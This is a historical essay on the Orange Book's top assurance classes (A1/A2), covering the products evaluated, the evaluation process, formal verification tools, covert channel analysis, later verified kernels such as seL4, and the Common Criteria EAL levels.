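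The effect of an official A2 would have depended on its wording. Under the strict 1982 wording, probably no system would have qualified for decades, since researchers did not complete a code-level proof for a general-purpose operating system kernel until seL4 in 2009. An empty class would have been awkward but not very misleading, because evaluators can at least check whether a developer has produced a machine-checked proof. A softer version, requiring proof only "where feasible", would have been more dangerous. Evaluators would have had to decide how much informal argument was enough, when they were already struggling to agree on what counted as an object in C2.

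The centre later took a bigger risk by publishing volumes that applied the Orange Book to networks and databases. Schaefer and several others objected that people knew far less about building such systems securely than about building a single secure computer. In 1989 Schaefer and two colleagues published a counterexample to a network architecture that complied with the A1 requirements.

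## Who reached class A1, and how were they evaluated?

With A2 gone, A1 was the highest rating a product could earn. Lipner counts 76 Orange Book evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, four of them at A1. The A1 products sold in tiny numbers, almost entirely to defence customers. Most big vendors sought C2, four classes lower, for their ordinary operating systems, and even there they argued at length with the evaluators about what the text required.

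### What A1 added to B3

Like B3 systems, A1 systems had to enforce the military rules for classified data. Developers usually took these rules from a mathematical model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. Under the rules, a user with a secret clearance cannot read a top-secret file, and a program handling secret data cannot write to an unclassified file. The second rule guards against programs with a hidden function that copies secrets where anyone can read them.

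Systems in classes B2, B3 and A1 all needed a formal model, a mathematical statement of the security policy. For A1, the developer also had to write a formal top-level specification, which describes in mathematical notation what each operation of the security code does, and use a proof tool endorsed by the National Computer Security Center to help show that the specification was consistent with the model. At B3, a convincing informal argument was enough.

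A1 developers also had to use formal methods to look for covert channels, which leak data through something not designed to carry it. For example, a program with access to secrets could fill a shared disk or leave some space on it, and an uncleared program could read the difference as a one or a zero. The last added requirement was trusted distribution, which let customers confirm that the system they received matched the master copy, in case someone had tampered with it on the way.

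Specialists disagreed about the value of proving only the design. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, quote both sides. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated proof tools, complained in 1985 that some projects had one team writing the code while an unrelated team wrote and proved the specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof." Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought that design proofs brought benefits soonest, because a proof about the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong. He also thought it unrealistic to prove a system from top to bottom, since the vendor would be several versions ahead by the time the evaluators finished.

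The ranked scale made A1 even harder to reach. A developer who wanted credit for a proof also had to build every feature that B3 required, so no class suited a simple device with a thorough proof. The required features made systems large; the kernel that Digital Equipment designed for A1 had almost 50,000 executable statements. European critics thought this complexity was part of the reason even design proofs were so difficult.

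### The products that reached it

Lipner's table includes repeat evaluations of the same product, so the number of different products is smaller than these figures suggest.

| Class | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

*Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) names three products that completed an A1 evaluation: Honeywell's SCOMP, Gemini's GEMSOS and a Boeing local network called MLS LAN. None found a market outside a narrow defence community, and none supported the programming interfaces of more familiar operating systems.

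SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, in 1985. It began as a communications processor for the Multics redesign that the Air Force abandoned, and Honeywell's government contracting arm turned it into a Unix-like system. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When the company moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring at most 5 percent more business than B3, so Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

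GEMSOS is a security kernel, a small core that makes all the access decisions in a system. Other manufacturers could build it into their own equipment. Aesec, the company that now sells GEMSOS, says the kernel's Cold War uses included a Pentagon system connecting IBM mainframes with terminals, a guard in the British Ministry of Defence's office network, and Blacker, a set of devices for securing the US military's data network.

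Blacker received its own A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Smith leaves it out, perhaps because it was a government project rather than a commercial product. It may be the fourth A1 entry in Lipner's table. The proof covered Blacker's rules for access to data but not its communications security functions. Blacker's developers had considered a security policy that covered both, but concluded that it exceeded both A1's requirements and the state of the art.

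LOCK, the government-funded project that aimed beyond A1, never finished an evaluation, but it provides the best record of what building to that class cost. Smith, who worked on it, puts the development cost from 1987 to 1992 at about $23 million. The formal specifications and proofs added 58 percent to the labour on the security-critical software. All the high-assurance work, including the extra analysis of the encryption, added 26 percent to the total software effort. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) had guessed that a properly designed secure core would cost perhaps 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one.

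LOCK used a separate processor to make security decisions and ran at about 97 percent of the speed of the hardware vendor's ordinary Unix system, well above the government's target of 80 percent. After another $9 million of development, it also led to a working product, a mail guard that passes email between military networks of different classifications. But Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls that the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and that the NSA did not want to repeat the whole process with a more portable version.

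### Digital's security kernel

Digital Equipment, a commercial vendor with far more customers than the defence specialists, conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. It had a research prototype running by 1984, but full field tests outside the company began only in late 1989, and Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than "living with an unprofitable offering."

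By then the VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and it was slower and more expensive than Digital's newer machines. The developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, to save time, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for many users sharing one computer, while much of the market had moved to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but didn't expect sales to cover the cost.

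The US government also shrank the market through the State Department's export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems, which would probably have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. The government had reasons for the controls, since good security abroad makes American intelligence gathering harder, but they restricted sales of products that another part of the government was trying to encourage.

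Some members of the team thought there were enough potential customers and were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. The field test had also gone well. But nobody had completed the formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, so the evaluators never got to examine the central piece of A1 evidence. The cancellation is good evidence of how Digital saw the market, but weaker evidence that its product was ready to pass.

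### What happened in an evaluation

The evaluators worked for the NSA or a few federally funded research organisations such as MITRE. They charged nothing, so the government had to ration their time. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988), a guide for vendors, explains how a product got into the queue and what happened next.

The vendor first declared any foreign interests in the company. It then sent a proposal with a technical description, the class it was aiming for, and the expected market, including known government requirements that the product would meet. Officials considered how useful the product would be to the government, whether the company could deliver it, and whether enough evaluators were free. If they accepted the proposal, the two sides signed an agreement under which the NSA gave guidance and the vendor handed over whatever information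 the evaluators needed.

In the next stage, a team studied the design documents, with little or no use of the product itself, and wrote an assessment with a provisional rating. A review board then checked that the team had applied the Orange Book the same way other teams did, and that the product was ready.

For the formal evaluation, the vendor had to freeze the version under examination. The team analysed the hardware, software and documentation in detail, checked them against the Orange Book's requirements, and tested the product. Depending on the class, the tests could include attempts to break in. If the product passed, the centre published a report and added the product to a public list of those evaluated. The rating applied only to one configuration on specified hardware.

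By the mid-1990s the centre had added a stricter entry check. About five evaluators spent seven to ten days, usually at the vendor's site, deciding whether the documents and tests were complete. The National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions* gives the evaluation time from that point as about a year for a typical C2 or B1 product, and longer for higher classes. The vendor's preparation took additional time.

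Evaluation was free, but vendors paid to train the evaluators, travel to meetings and write documents, and their developers had to leave other work to answer questions. Smith calls this "incredibly costly" and gives it as one reason the scheme won little support from commercial vendors. The centre eventually let a vendor's own security analyst assess changes to an already rated product, subject to approval by a government board. This made ratings easier to keep up to date but left much of the checking to the vendor.

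### How evaluators filled the gaps in the text

Where the Orange Book was ambiguous, a group of senior evaluators drafted an "interpretation" specifying the acceptable reading. They posted it for comment on Dockmaster, a computer that evaluators and vendors shared, revised it, and announced the final version. Evaluators then judged products against both the original wording and the interpretations. The centre maintained an annotated edition of the Orange Book with all the interpretations inserted. It also had many guidebooks, but these were only advice.

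Some process for settling disputes was unavoidable, because two teams that read the same sentence differently would have given different ratings to equivalent products. This one was fair on paper, but Lipner reports that vendors found it opaque and one-sided. The discussion forum on Dockmaster collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One from 1988 defined "security relevant" as anything that the evaluation community felt might be relevant to system security, a definition that a vendor could hardly design a product to meet in advance.

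One of Lipner's sources had worked for a vendor whose product was a distributed system in which a dedicated microcomputer, running only evaluated software, enforced the security rules. The product controlled access to individual files in a way that was new to the evaluators, who made the vendor build an extra tool to report who had access to what in a form they could follow. The evaluators also insisted that a computer used only for administration must isolate its security code from other programs, although it ran no untrusted software and had no ordinary users. The former employee thought that the evaluators "made up" an interpretation when a product did not match their idea of how a system should work.

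This growth in requirements is usually called criteria creep. Each new ruling could be reasonable, and the evaluators may well have caught real weaknesses this way. But it was hard on vendors, who committed to a design based on the published text and learned what some of that text meant only when a team examined the result. Vendors with unusual designs probably suffered most, because no earlier case had settled the questions those designs raised.

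LOCK's developers tried to settle the questions before designing the system. They wrote an annotated version of the A1 requirements that defined the terms precisely and explained how the definitions fitted the published wording. According to Smith, the exercise uncovered ambiguities that could have led to security flaws. It was a sensible precaution, but easier for a contractor with government funding than for a company trying to release a commercial product on time.

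### Documents that developers did not use

For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required vendors to supply only a guide to the security features for users, a manual for administrators, records of security tests, and a limited description of the design. The description had to explain the general approach to protection and the interfaces between modules, and at B1 also include an informal model of the security policy.

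By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much fuller design documents even at these classes, because they said they could not understand the products without them. Their complaint was reasonable, since commercial vendors often left parts of a system undocumented or did not update the documents when the code changed. But the vendors thought such demands excessive for products with moderate security aims. The evaluators prevailed, so vendors hired extra staff or contractors to write the documents. Lipner says these documents served to satisfy the evaluators and not to guide the developers.

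This is an early, partial form of box-ticking. Evaluators did use the documents to find their way around a product, and they also tested the product. But developers learned nothing from an expensive description of their own work, and nobody had much reason to keep the description accurate after the product received its rating.

The same thing could happen to mathematical specifications. On an early project at the System Development Corporation, which later built Blacker, ordinary programmers couldn't follow the formal notation, so the company gave the job to a separate team of mathematicians. The programmers finished first and had changed the design without updating its description, so the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code. A proof about such a specification might still reveal a flaw, but too late to shape the design.

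For Blacker, the company taught the programmers the notation and the mathematicians the programming tools. It also made the mathematicians review the design documents and later the code, which uncovered problems early. The paperwork for A1 could therefore improve the engineering, but only if a company paid for the two groups to work together. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Digital's team never quite managed this collaboration.

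### Why vendors stopped at B1

The Orange Book expected vendors to start with C2 and move up to higher classes. B1 was the first class with mandatory access control, in which users cannot override the classification labels. People at the centre called B1 "training wheels". Once vendors had added labels to an existing product and customers had grown used to them, the market was expected to support the harder work of building B2, B3 and A1 systems.

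An early draft of the B1 requirements called for labels but did not make the system stop a program from copying classified data into a less protected file. The final text added that requirement so that people writing applications would face the same rules on a B1 system as on a higher one. This change made sense only if higher systems were going to be common.

By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems with a rating of B2 or above. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, but then gave it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to market it. Many more B1 products appeared during the 1990s, but Lipner knows of no new projects aimed at B2 or higher. Smith adds that most vendors of systems for mixed classifications stopped at B1, although the Defense Department's guidance did not recommend B1 for that use.

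Part of the reason was technical. A vendor could reach B1 by adding labels to an old system, but B3 required security code small and separate enough for evaluators to analyse, which usually meant starting again.

Demand was the larger problem. Government buyers would ask for strong security in a call for bids and then waive or weaken the requirement. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which slow development and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, buyers chose cheaper and newer ones, and low sales pushed the prices of secure products up further. Banks had money and serious security worries, but they cared more about unauthorised changes to data than about disclosure, and had no equivalent of the military's clearance levels. Even some military tasks fitted the Bell–LaPadula rules badly. In a trial of a military message system, the Naval Research Laboratory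 found that enforcing the rules strictly made email almost unusable.

The centre turned its attention to the bottom of the scale. A 1987 government policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations increased, but later than the 1992 target, with 28 of the 76 in Lipner's table dating from 1994 and 1995. Because most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, government buyers could hardly avoid buying a rated system.

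A rating could apply to a configuration different from the one people used. In the summer of 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating that applied only to a computer with no network connection and with its floppy disk drives disabled, a setup that few offices probably wanted.

### Missing buyers or a missing test?

If the aim was a good supply of highly secure systems with mandatory controls, Lipner finds it hard to call the result "anything but failure". The case for success is better at the lower end, since user-controlled file permissions and the other features required by C2 are now common. But Lipner is unsure whether vendors would have added them anyway, or whether the evaluators' particular demands were worth the expense. The harm seems to Lipner to outweigh the benefit, partly because the Orange Book led researchers to work on mandatory controls that customers did not want.

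Schell, who had defended the ranked scale during its drafting, blamed the computing community instead. In 2001 Schell argued that the science needed to build verifiably secure systems already existed, but that the community lacked "the discipline, tenacity and will" to use it. Schell (2017) was still making the case, and urged the US government to pay for prototypes that would protect the power grid with an A1-type kernel, and to develop a market for them.

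Neither Lipner nor Schell is a neutral judge. Lipner cancelled Digital's kernel, and by 2017 Schell was president of Aesec, which sells GEMSOS. But they disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Schell assumes in his proposal that such a market will not appear unless the government creates it, which is close to what Lipner concluded at Digital. The record of waived requirements and export controls supports Schell's complaint that the government never followed through, but the banks stayed away for other reasons.

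The history of B1 suggests that few systems reached A1 mainly because few customers wanted them. B1 systems enforced much the same labels as A1 systems but needed no formal proof, and evaluators rated plenty of them. Commercial customers still had little use for the labels, which immature proof tools can't explain. SCOMP is further evidence, because Honeywell already knew how to pass at A1 when it decided that a second A1 rating wasn't worth the money.

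The evaluation method probably drove away some buyers as well. Blacker spent five years in evaluation, and few commercial products would still be attractive after that long. A quicker and cheaper method would have given A1 products a better chance. But it would not have saved Digital's kernel, whose hardware was already ageing before anyone had finished the evidence for a formal evaluation.

The government had secured buyers for C2 products, but the test was weak because evaluators were still deciding what the terms meant while they evaluated products. Vendors complained but kept submitting products.

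## Did the top class produce better verification tools?

There is little evidence that the A1 class produced better verification tools, which could have made it worthwhile even though only four of the 76 Orange Book evaluations ended in that rating. The proof tools predate the Orange Book, which fitted its requirement to them. The case is stronger for the search for covert channels, although its best-known method also predates the book. The team that finally proved the code of a whole kernel, much as A2 would have required, did so as publicly funded research, 26 years after the Orange Book dropped A2.

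### The proof tools were already there

*Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (Mayer and Lu, 1989), written for tool developers on behalf of the National Computer Security Center, explains the three parts of a verification tool of the period. The user described the system and its required properties in a specification language. A processor turned the description into statements to prove, and a theorem prover, usually guided by a person, tried to prove them. For a secure design, the main statements were that the system starts in a secure state and that no operation can take it from a secure state to an insecure one. If both are true, no sequence of operations can make the system insecure.

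The centre endorsed three toolsets for A1 work.

| Toolset | Developer | Early project | On the endorsed list in December 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM), with the language SPECIAL | SRI | Provably Secure Operating System | No |
| Gypsy | University of Texas, later Computational Logic | Encrypted Packet Interface | Yes, in a version evaluated in July 1987 |
| Formal Development Methodology, with the language Ina Jo | System Development Corporation, later Unisys | Autodin II, a military network | Yes, in a version evaluated in January 1988 |

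HDM described a system as a stack of layers, each with its own formal specification. SRI began applying its methods to an operating system in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification. By 1980 its researchers were suggesting that the "P" in the project's name might stand for "potentially", because the full proofs were not yet done.

Gypsy was a language for both specifications and programs, so its users could extend a proof from the design to the code. On the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines, trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. The field probably had fewer than 200 such specialists. Security kernels were much larger than that program, and MacKenzie and Pottinger say A1 did not require proofs about code because verification was this slow.

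Ina Jo is the most interesting of the three because an earlier mandate had already put it to use. In 1976 the Defense Department awarded a contract for Autodin II, which was to have a security kernel and formal verification. The request for proposals did not adequately define "kernel" or the requirements for formal specification, and the parties fought in court over what a formal specification was. The system gained its security certification two and a half years late, but the department cancelled it in 1982.

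The dates make it very unlikely that the Orange Book created these tools. The Ina Jo reference manual is from November 1980, and Schaefer dates the first published draft of the criteria to 24 May 1982. Government agencies responsible for secure computing had supported SRI's work with a series of grants in the 1970s, and computer security money often funded the other tools too.

The prospect of a standard may still have helped. In 1980 Stephen Walker, who ran the Defense Department's Computer Security Initiative, said he had made verification its main technology development activity because the supply of trusted systems depended on it. He was also campaigning for a centre to evaluate such systems, so the officials planning the ratings had a reason to fund the tools. But the money came from research budgets, before there was an A1 rating for vendors to pursue.

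The best evidence of improvement after 1983 is that the System Development Corporation's methods and tools improved considerably between its troubles on Autodin II and the A1 rating for Blacker. Blacker was a government programme too, so public money also funded this improvement, though it was spent to earn the rating.

### How the endorsed list slowed the tools down

A developer aiming for A1 had to produce proofs consistent with the state of the art of a particular endorsed tool. The centre and the developer signed an agreement naming the tool and its version. The developer could keep using that version even if the centre later replaced it, and evaluators could recheck the proofs on the same program, which was sensible when an evaluation could last five years.

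But the arrangement discouraged developers from using improvements. Toolmakers were constantly correcting and extending their software, so the endorsed version was often not the best available. A developer could use a newer version only if the evaluators could check the resulting proofs on an endorsed one. If the two versions were incompatible, the developer might have to rework the proofs substantially.

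Getting a new tool onto the list was also hard. The centre had few people to evaluate and support tools, so it considered only those that offered something significant that the endorsed ones lacked. At first it had no written guidelines and judged tools by their stability, support arrangements and acceptance among specialists. These criteria favour tools already in use. SRI's successor to HDM, Enhanced HDM, was not on the list at the end of 1991, though that may reflect SRI's priorities as much as the centre's.

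The National Security Agency's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992) shows how little the list of endorsed tools had changed. It had two tools, both in versions that the centre had evaluated about four years earlier against drafts of the guidelines that Mayer and Lu published in 1989. The evaluators had found that Gypsy, a tool for mathematical proof, met every requirement "at the minimum level". They called its lack of a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its statements mean, a serious shortcoming. But Gypsy was also the only endorsed tool that could handle proofs about code, the area where progress mattered most, so removing it would have left no endorsed tool for that work.

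Endorsement also meant that toolmakers had to convert their software to run on Multics, the operating system of the centre's shared computer Dockmaster, and that the tools became subject to export controls. Dockmaster accounts were open only to US citizens and permanent residents, who had to connect from within the continental United States. Walker complained bitterly to NSA managers that the conversions used up everyone's energy just as the world was moving to stand-alone machines, and that the restrictions then kept people from using the results. Walker thought the agency was killing technologies it should have been promoting.

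Walker was not a neutral critic, having wanted a more open programme from the start, but the centre's own guidelines partly support the complaint. Mayer and Lu required tools to run on commonly used computers, so that users would not have to buy "expensive or outdated machines". They also asked for several useful features, including an independent program to check finished proofs and a way to track which proofs a design change had invalidated. The guidelines were a decent specification for better tools, but they came with neither the money to build those tools nor a large market for them.

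### Leaks that the proofs did not cover

In the mid-1970s, Jonathan Millen of MITRE finished proving that an experimental security kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. The kernel's designer then explained at a meeting how a program with access to secrets could signal to an uncleared one by using up the disk quota. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that he found this "profoundly disturbing". The proof was correct, but the model's rules covered reading and writing files, so they did not apply to signals sent through the remaining disk quota.

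The disk quota is a storage channel, in which the sender changes something that the receiver can later observe. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. Around 1976 Tom Van Vleck, a Multics developer, told his colleague Bob Mullen that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. Van Vleck (1990) writes in *Timing Channels* that a few days later Mullen showed him two processes. Anything typed into one came out of the other after a few seconds, at the speed of a teletype. They communicated by causing page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in main memory, and measuring how long each one took.

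Nobody knew how to build a practical shared computer without any such channels, because programs that share a disk, a processor or a clock can always affect one another a little. So from B2 upwards, the Orange Book required developers to search for channels, estimate how fast each could leak data, and make the system able to log the use of the storage channels they found. Since the control was still immature, developers had to report the remaining channels honestly rather than eliminate them all.

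### Kemmerer's matrix

The best-known search method is the shared resource matrix. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* demonstrated it on descriptions of the same system in English, a formal specification and a programming language. The analyst lists the operations that programs can call and the properties of shared resources that those operations read (R) or modify (M).

Suppose a system locks a file while anyone has it open for reading, and refuses to write to it until the reader closes it. The matrix might look like this:

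| Operation | Contents of the file | Lock on the file | Free disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for reading | | M | |
| Read | R | *R* | *R* |
| Write | M | R | R, M |
| Close | | M | |

The entries in italics come from a second pass, which checks for indirect reading. Whether a write succeeds depends on the lock and the free space, and a successful write changes the contents. Anyone who reads the contents can therefore learn something about the lock and the free space.

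The analyst then examines each column that contains both an R and an M, and asks whether a program with access to secrets could modify something that an uncleared program can read. The access rules already prevent this for a file's contents, because a top-secret program cannot write to an unclassified file. But it may read one, and reading locks the file. An uncleared program can keep trying to write to the file, treating each failure as a one and each success as a zero. Free disk space can carry a signal in the same way.

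Finally, the analyst has to work out whether anyone could use the channel in practice. Some candidates carry no useful information, some lead from a program back to itself, and some duplicate a legal route.

Instead of the matrix, analysts could use tools that automatically traced the flow of information through a specification. These tools missed nothing in the text they analysed, but they raised many false alarms. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the centre's official guide, reports that one such tool left 68 formulas unproved for SCOMP, the first A1 product, and that only 14 of these were real channels. On a twenty-line program in Ina Jo, another tool flagged 117 illegal flows, all but one of them false. Millen says the tools were used only a few times, partly because programmers disliked writing formal specifications, and that people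 preferred the matrix because it needed little more than a list of commands.

Gligor compared a matrix based on the Xenix reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code and found that the matrix had missed about half of the relevant operations for one property and a third for another. An evaluator who saw only the matrix would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

The matrix appeared slightly too early to be a good example of a method created by a requirement. *Shared resource matrix methodology* came out in 1983, the same year as the Orange Book, but it cites a university report on the method from November 1981, six months before the first published draft of the criteria. Researchers had been publishing on the problem since 1973.

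The requirement did help spread the matrix and prompt further work. The National Computer Security Center's *Endorsed Tools List* records that the Ina Jo toolset came to include a program to generate the matrix. Others developed a way to find storage channels in source code. Applying it to Secure Xenix took them two programmer-years, and they then automated part of the work. From 1989 to 1991 the centre ran a working group that collected examples of channels for the official guide. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, but without the requirement few vendors would have spent years looking for leaks their customers had never heard of.

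### How slow is slow enough?

The Orange Book also included a guideline on acceptable leak rates. Developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, and slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less. Systems should log the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second and could ignore slower ones. A rate above 100 bits per second seemed inappropriate for a secure system, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed.

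Gligor concedes that no specific policy justified the two lower figures. They reflected a judgement that closing channels makes systems slower and that 1 bit per second was tolerable in most environments. Millen points out that the most valuable secret on a computer may be a 512-bit encryption key. At 1 bit per second, such a key leaks in under nine minutes. Even at 0.1 bits per second, the rate developers could ignore, it leaks in less than an hour and a half.

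Hardware soon made the limits on covert channel speed look unrealistic, and systems seldom if ever met them. By 1999 Millen knew of nearly unavoidable channels that ran at thousands of bits per second, such as those that arise when programs compete for the path between processor and memory.

Even so, the numbers helped because they gave engineers something to measure and reduce. A developer could demonstrate a channel, time it, add a countermeasure and time it again. Some fixes were simple. If a system numbers new programs consecutively, one program can signal to another by starting extra programs, and random numbering nearly eliminates this with negligible overhead. For channels that rely on filling up a shared resource, developers could delay the error message, which ordinary users rarely see.

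The most inventive countermeasure came from Digital's VAX security kernel. The receiver in a timing channel needs an accurate clock, so the engineers introduced "fuzzy time", which randomly varies the time a program sees relative to real time and so blurs the signal. Gligor reports that this reduced the system's performance by 5 to 6 percent. The work was published in 1991, long after the Orange Book, and came from a commercial vendor seeking an A1 rating. Ordinary customers were not asking for protection against page-fault signalling, so the rating is the most likely reason Digital did the work.

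Fuzzy time is the clearest example here of a company developing a new technique because a demanding class existed. Digital cancelled the product in 1990, so the example is a modest one.

This part of the standard worked better than the requirement for proofs in one respect. It required developers to search for leaks, measure their rates and record the results, but it did not demand a system without leaks or an approved search method. Its weakness was that evaluators could confirm every channel on a developer's list and still not know how many were missing.

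Covert channels were also a practical concern. Millen reports that when Bob Morris, a former NSA scientist, was asked at a workshop whether anyone had ever tried to exploit one maliciously, he answered only "Yes."

### The kernel that came later

Industry made little use of formal methods in the 1990s. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) attributes this to extra development cost, difficult mathematics and poor tools, and credits extensive research and development since then with reducing all three. One milestone was seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers published a proof of its code in 2009.

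The proof worked by refinement. The developers wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do and proved that the C program behaves only in ways the description allows. Their later proofs connect the abstract description to security properties such as confidentiality, and the C program to the binary code the machine runs. This is the link from design to finished code that A2 had required.

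The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, some 11 for work specific to seL4 and the rest for reusable tools and libraries. Assuming 220 working days a year, that is roughly two lines per person per day, or between three and four without the tools and libraries. The Gypsy specialists had managed two to six. The comparison is crude, because a kernel written in C is much harder to verify than a program written in a language designed for proof. But it suggests that code proofs still took a lot of labor in 2009. The main change was that a team could finish one for a whole kernel. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles had stopped after verifying 35 to 40 percent of theirs.

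The 2009 proof also had gaps, because it assumed that the compiler, the small amount of assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of memory caches and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work on the binary code removed the need to trust the compiler, but A2 had also called for formal analysis of the hardware. The National Academies caution that formal models can leave out details such as timing, which Mullen had exploited on Multics.

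Nor would seL4 by itself have earned an A2 rating, because it leaves user accounts and security logs to other software.

Compiler verification, which Jelen had put off to a class above A2, came from France. In 2005 the public research laboratory INRIA released CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of its main stages. Researchers who tested several compilers with random programs found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream ones but only a handful in CompCert, all in parts that the proof did not cover. Airbus and a few other companies have since adopted CompCert.

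The American criteria contributed little directly to either project. seL4 came from NICTA, a research centre funded mainly by the Australian government. Its developers used Isabelle, a proof assistant from universities in Cambridge and Munich, rather than any of the three toolsets on the endorsed list.

The indirect influence on verification tools was larger. The idea of a security kernel small enough to verify goes back to Roger Schell and the US Air Force's research programme in 1972, which also led to the Orange Book. But Schell's idea was more than ten years old when the Orange Book appeared, and the Orange Book needed only one page, headed "Beyond Class (A1)", to state the goal of code verification. Researchers then needed steady funding for work that no vendor could have sold, and A1 customers never provided it.

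## How have the top levels of the Common Criteria been used and audited?

The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, attracted the paying customers that A1 never had. In 2024 companies earned 49 certificates at EAL6, the second-highest of the standard's seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, typically for chips like those in bank cards and passports. Yet evaluators missed serious flaws in highly certified chips for years, one of them through about 80 certifications. The United States has replaced the levels with narrower tests that any laboratory can repeat.

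### How a product gets a certificate

A company that wants to certify a passport chip first writes a security target, which defines which parts of the product the evaluation covers, which security features they provide, which threats they must resist, and what the company assumes about the environment the product will be used in. Most companies start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, a yearly count by a Spanish testing laboratory, lists 382 certified products for 2024. Of these, 323 used a profile, including 80 that used the same profile for security chips.

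The company then hires an accredited laboratory to check the product against the security target. Orange Book evaluators charged nothing, but here the company pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. A national certification body, such as the BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, issues the certificate based on the laboratory's evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the process takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The public can read the security target and a summary report, but the laboratory's detailed methods and results usually stay confidential, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

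Products often build on one another's certificates. A chipmaker certifies a chip together with its cryptographic software, a second company puts an operating system on the chip, and a third adds a passport application. Relying on the earlier evaluations saves work, but a flaw in the chip or its software affects every product built on it. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of these links, reports that the German and Dutch certification bodies therefore require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months.

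### What the top three levels add

The levels differ in how much evidence the developer must supply and how thoroughly the evaluators must examine it. Up to EAL4, the documents and tests produced in careful commercial development are enough, but the higher levels require specialist work.

| Level | What it adds to the level below | Certificates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL5 | A design description in a structured notation instead of ordinary prose; well-organised code; tests against a more capable attacker | 75 |
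| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security policy; a complete mapping between the design and the source code; tests against the most capable attacker on the scale | 49 |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification of the product's interfaces and high-level design, with a proof that the two agree; evaluators repeat all the developer's tests | 1 |

Like A1, EAL7 requires a proof only of the design. Janovsky and colleagues note that the standard still does not require a proof about the finished program, despite recent advances in verification.

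The Common Criteria dropped the rule that tied each Orange Book class to a fixed set of features. A vendor now chooses the features in the security target, so a simple device with a thorough proof can reach the highest level. Vendors can also add individual requirements from higher levels, which puts a plus sign after the rating. The Common Criteria Portal's official list, *Certified Products*, includes Spain's electronic passport at EAL4+. Its developer added the hardest attack tests, which EAL6 requires, to the lighter paperwork of EAL4, so the passport faced a stronger simulated attacker than an ordinary EAL5 product does.

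### Diodes, kernels and chips

Certificates at EAL7, the highest level, are rare. jtsec counts six from 2020 to 2024, about 0.3 percent of the total. Its *CC Cert Stats 2018* reports none for 2017, and its *CC Cert Stats 2019* reports none for 2019. At the two levels below, the yearly number of certificates rose between 2019 and 2024, from 27 to 49 at EAL6 and from 51 to 75 at EAL5, while the total for all products hardly changed.

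At least two of the recent EAL7 products are data diodes, one from the Dutch company Fox-IT and one from Arbit Cyber Defence Systems. A data diode connects two networks so that data can travel in only one direction. In a typical design, one side has a light source but no detector and the other has a detector but no light source, so there is no physical path back. A mathematical treatment is practical because the central claim can be stated in one sentence and the device needs little or no software to fulfil it. The claim is also narrow, since a diode does nothing to stop malware from travelling in the permitted direction.

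Fox-IT's diode illustrates that a level measures the evidence about a product's design. Singapore certified the diode at EAL4+ in 2020, and the Netherlands certified what appear to be the same two models at EAL7+ in 2023. Both certificates include the hardest attack tests. The Dutch certificate gives customers better evidence about the design of what is probably the same device.

Separation kernels, small operating system cores that isolate programs on the same computer from each other, have also reached the upper levels. The American scheme certified one, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, at EAL6+ in 2008.

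Most high-level certificates go to chips and smart cards. In *Chain of trust*, smart cards account for 32 percent of all certificates, and 97 percent of them are at EAL4 or higher. Their makers have good reason to pay for evaluation, because a thief can take a bank card home and attack it at leisure. The chips are also unusually well suited to evaluation because, as Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK*, manufacturers keep the hardware, software and communication simple so that there is less to attack and audit.

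Certification delays mean chipmakers have to sell technology that can look outdated. The same problem was one reason Digital cancelled its security kernel. Bank and passport customers evidently accept older technology, perhaps because a card has to do the same few things for years and isn't expected to match the speed of a new laptop.

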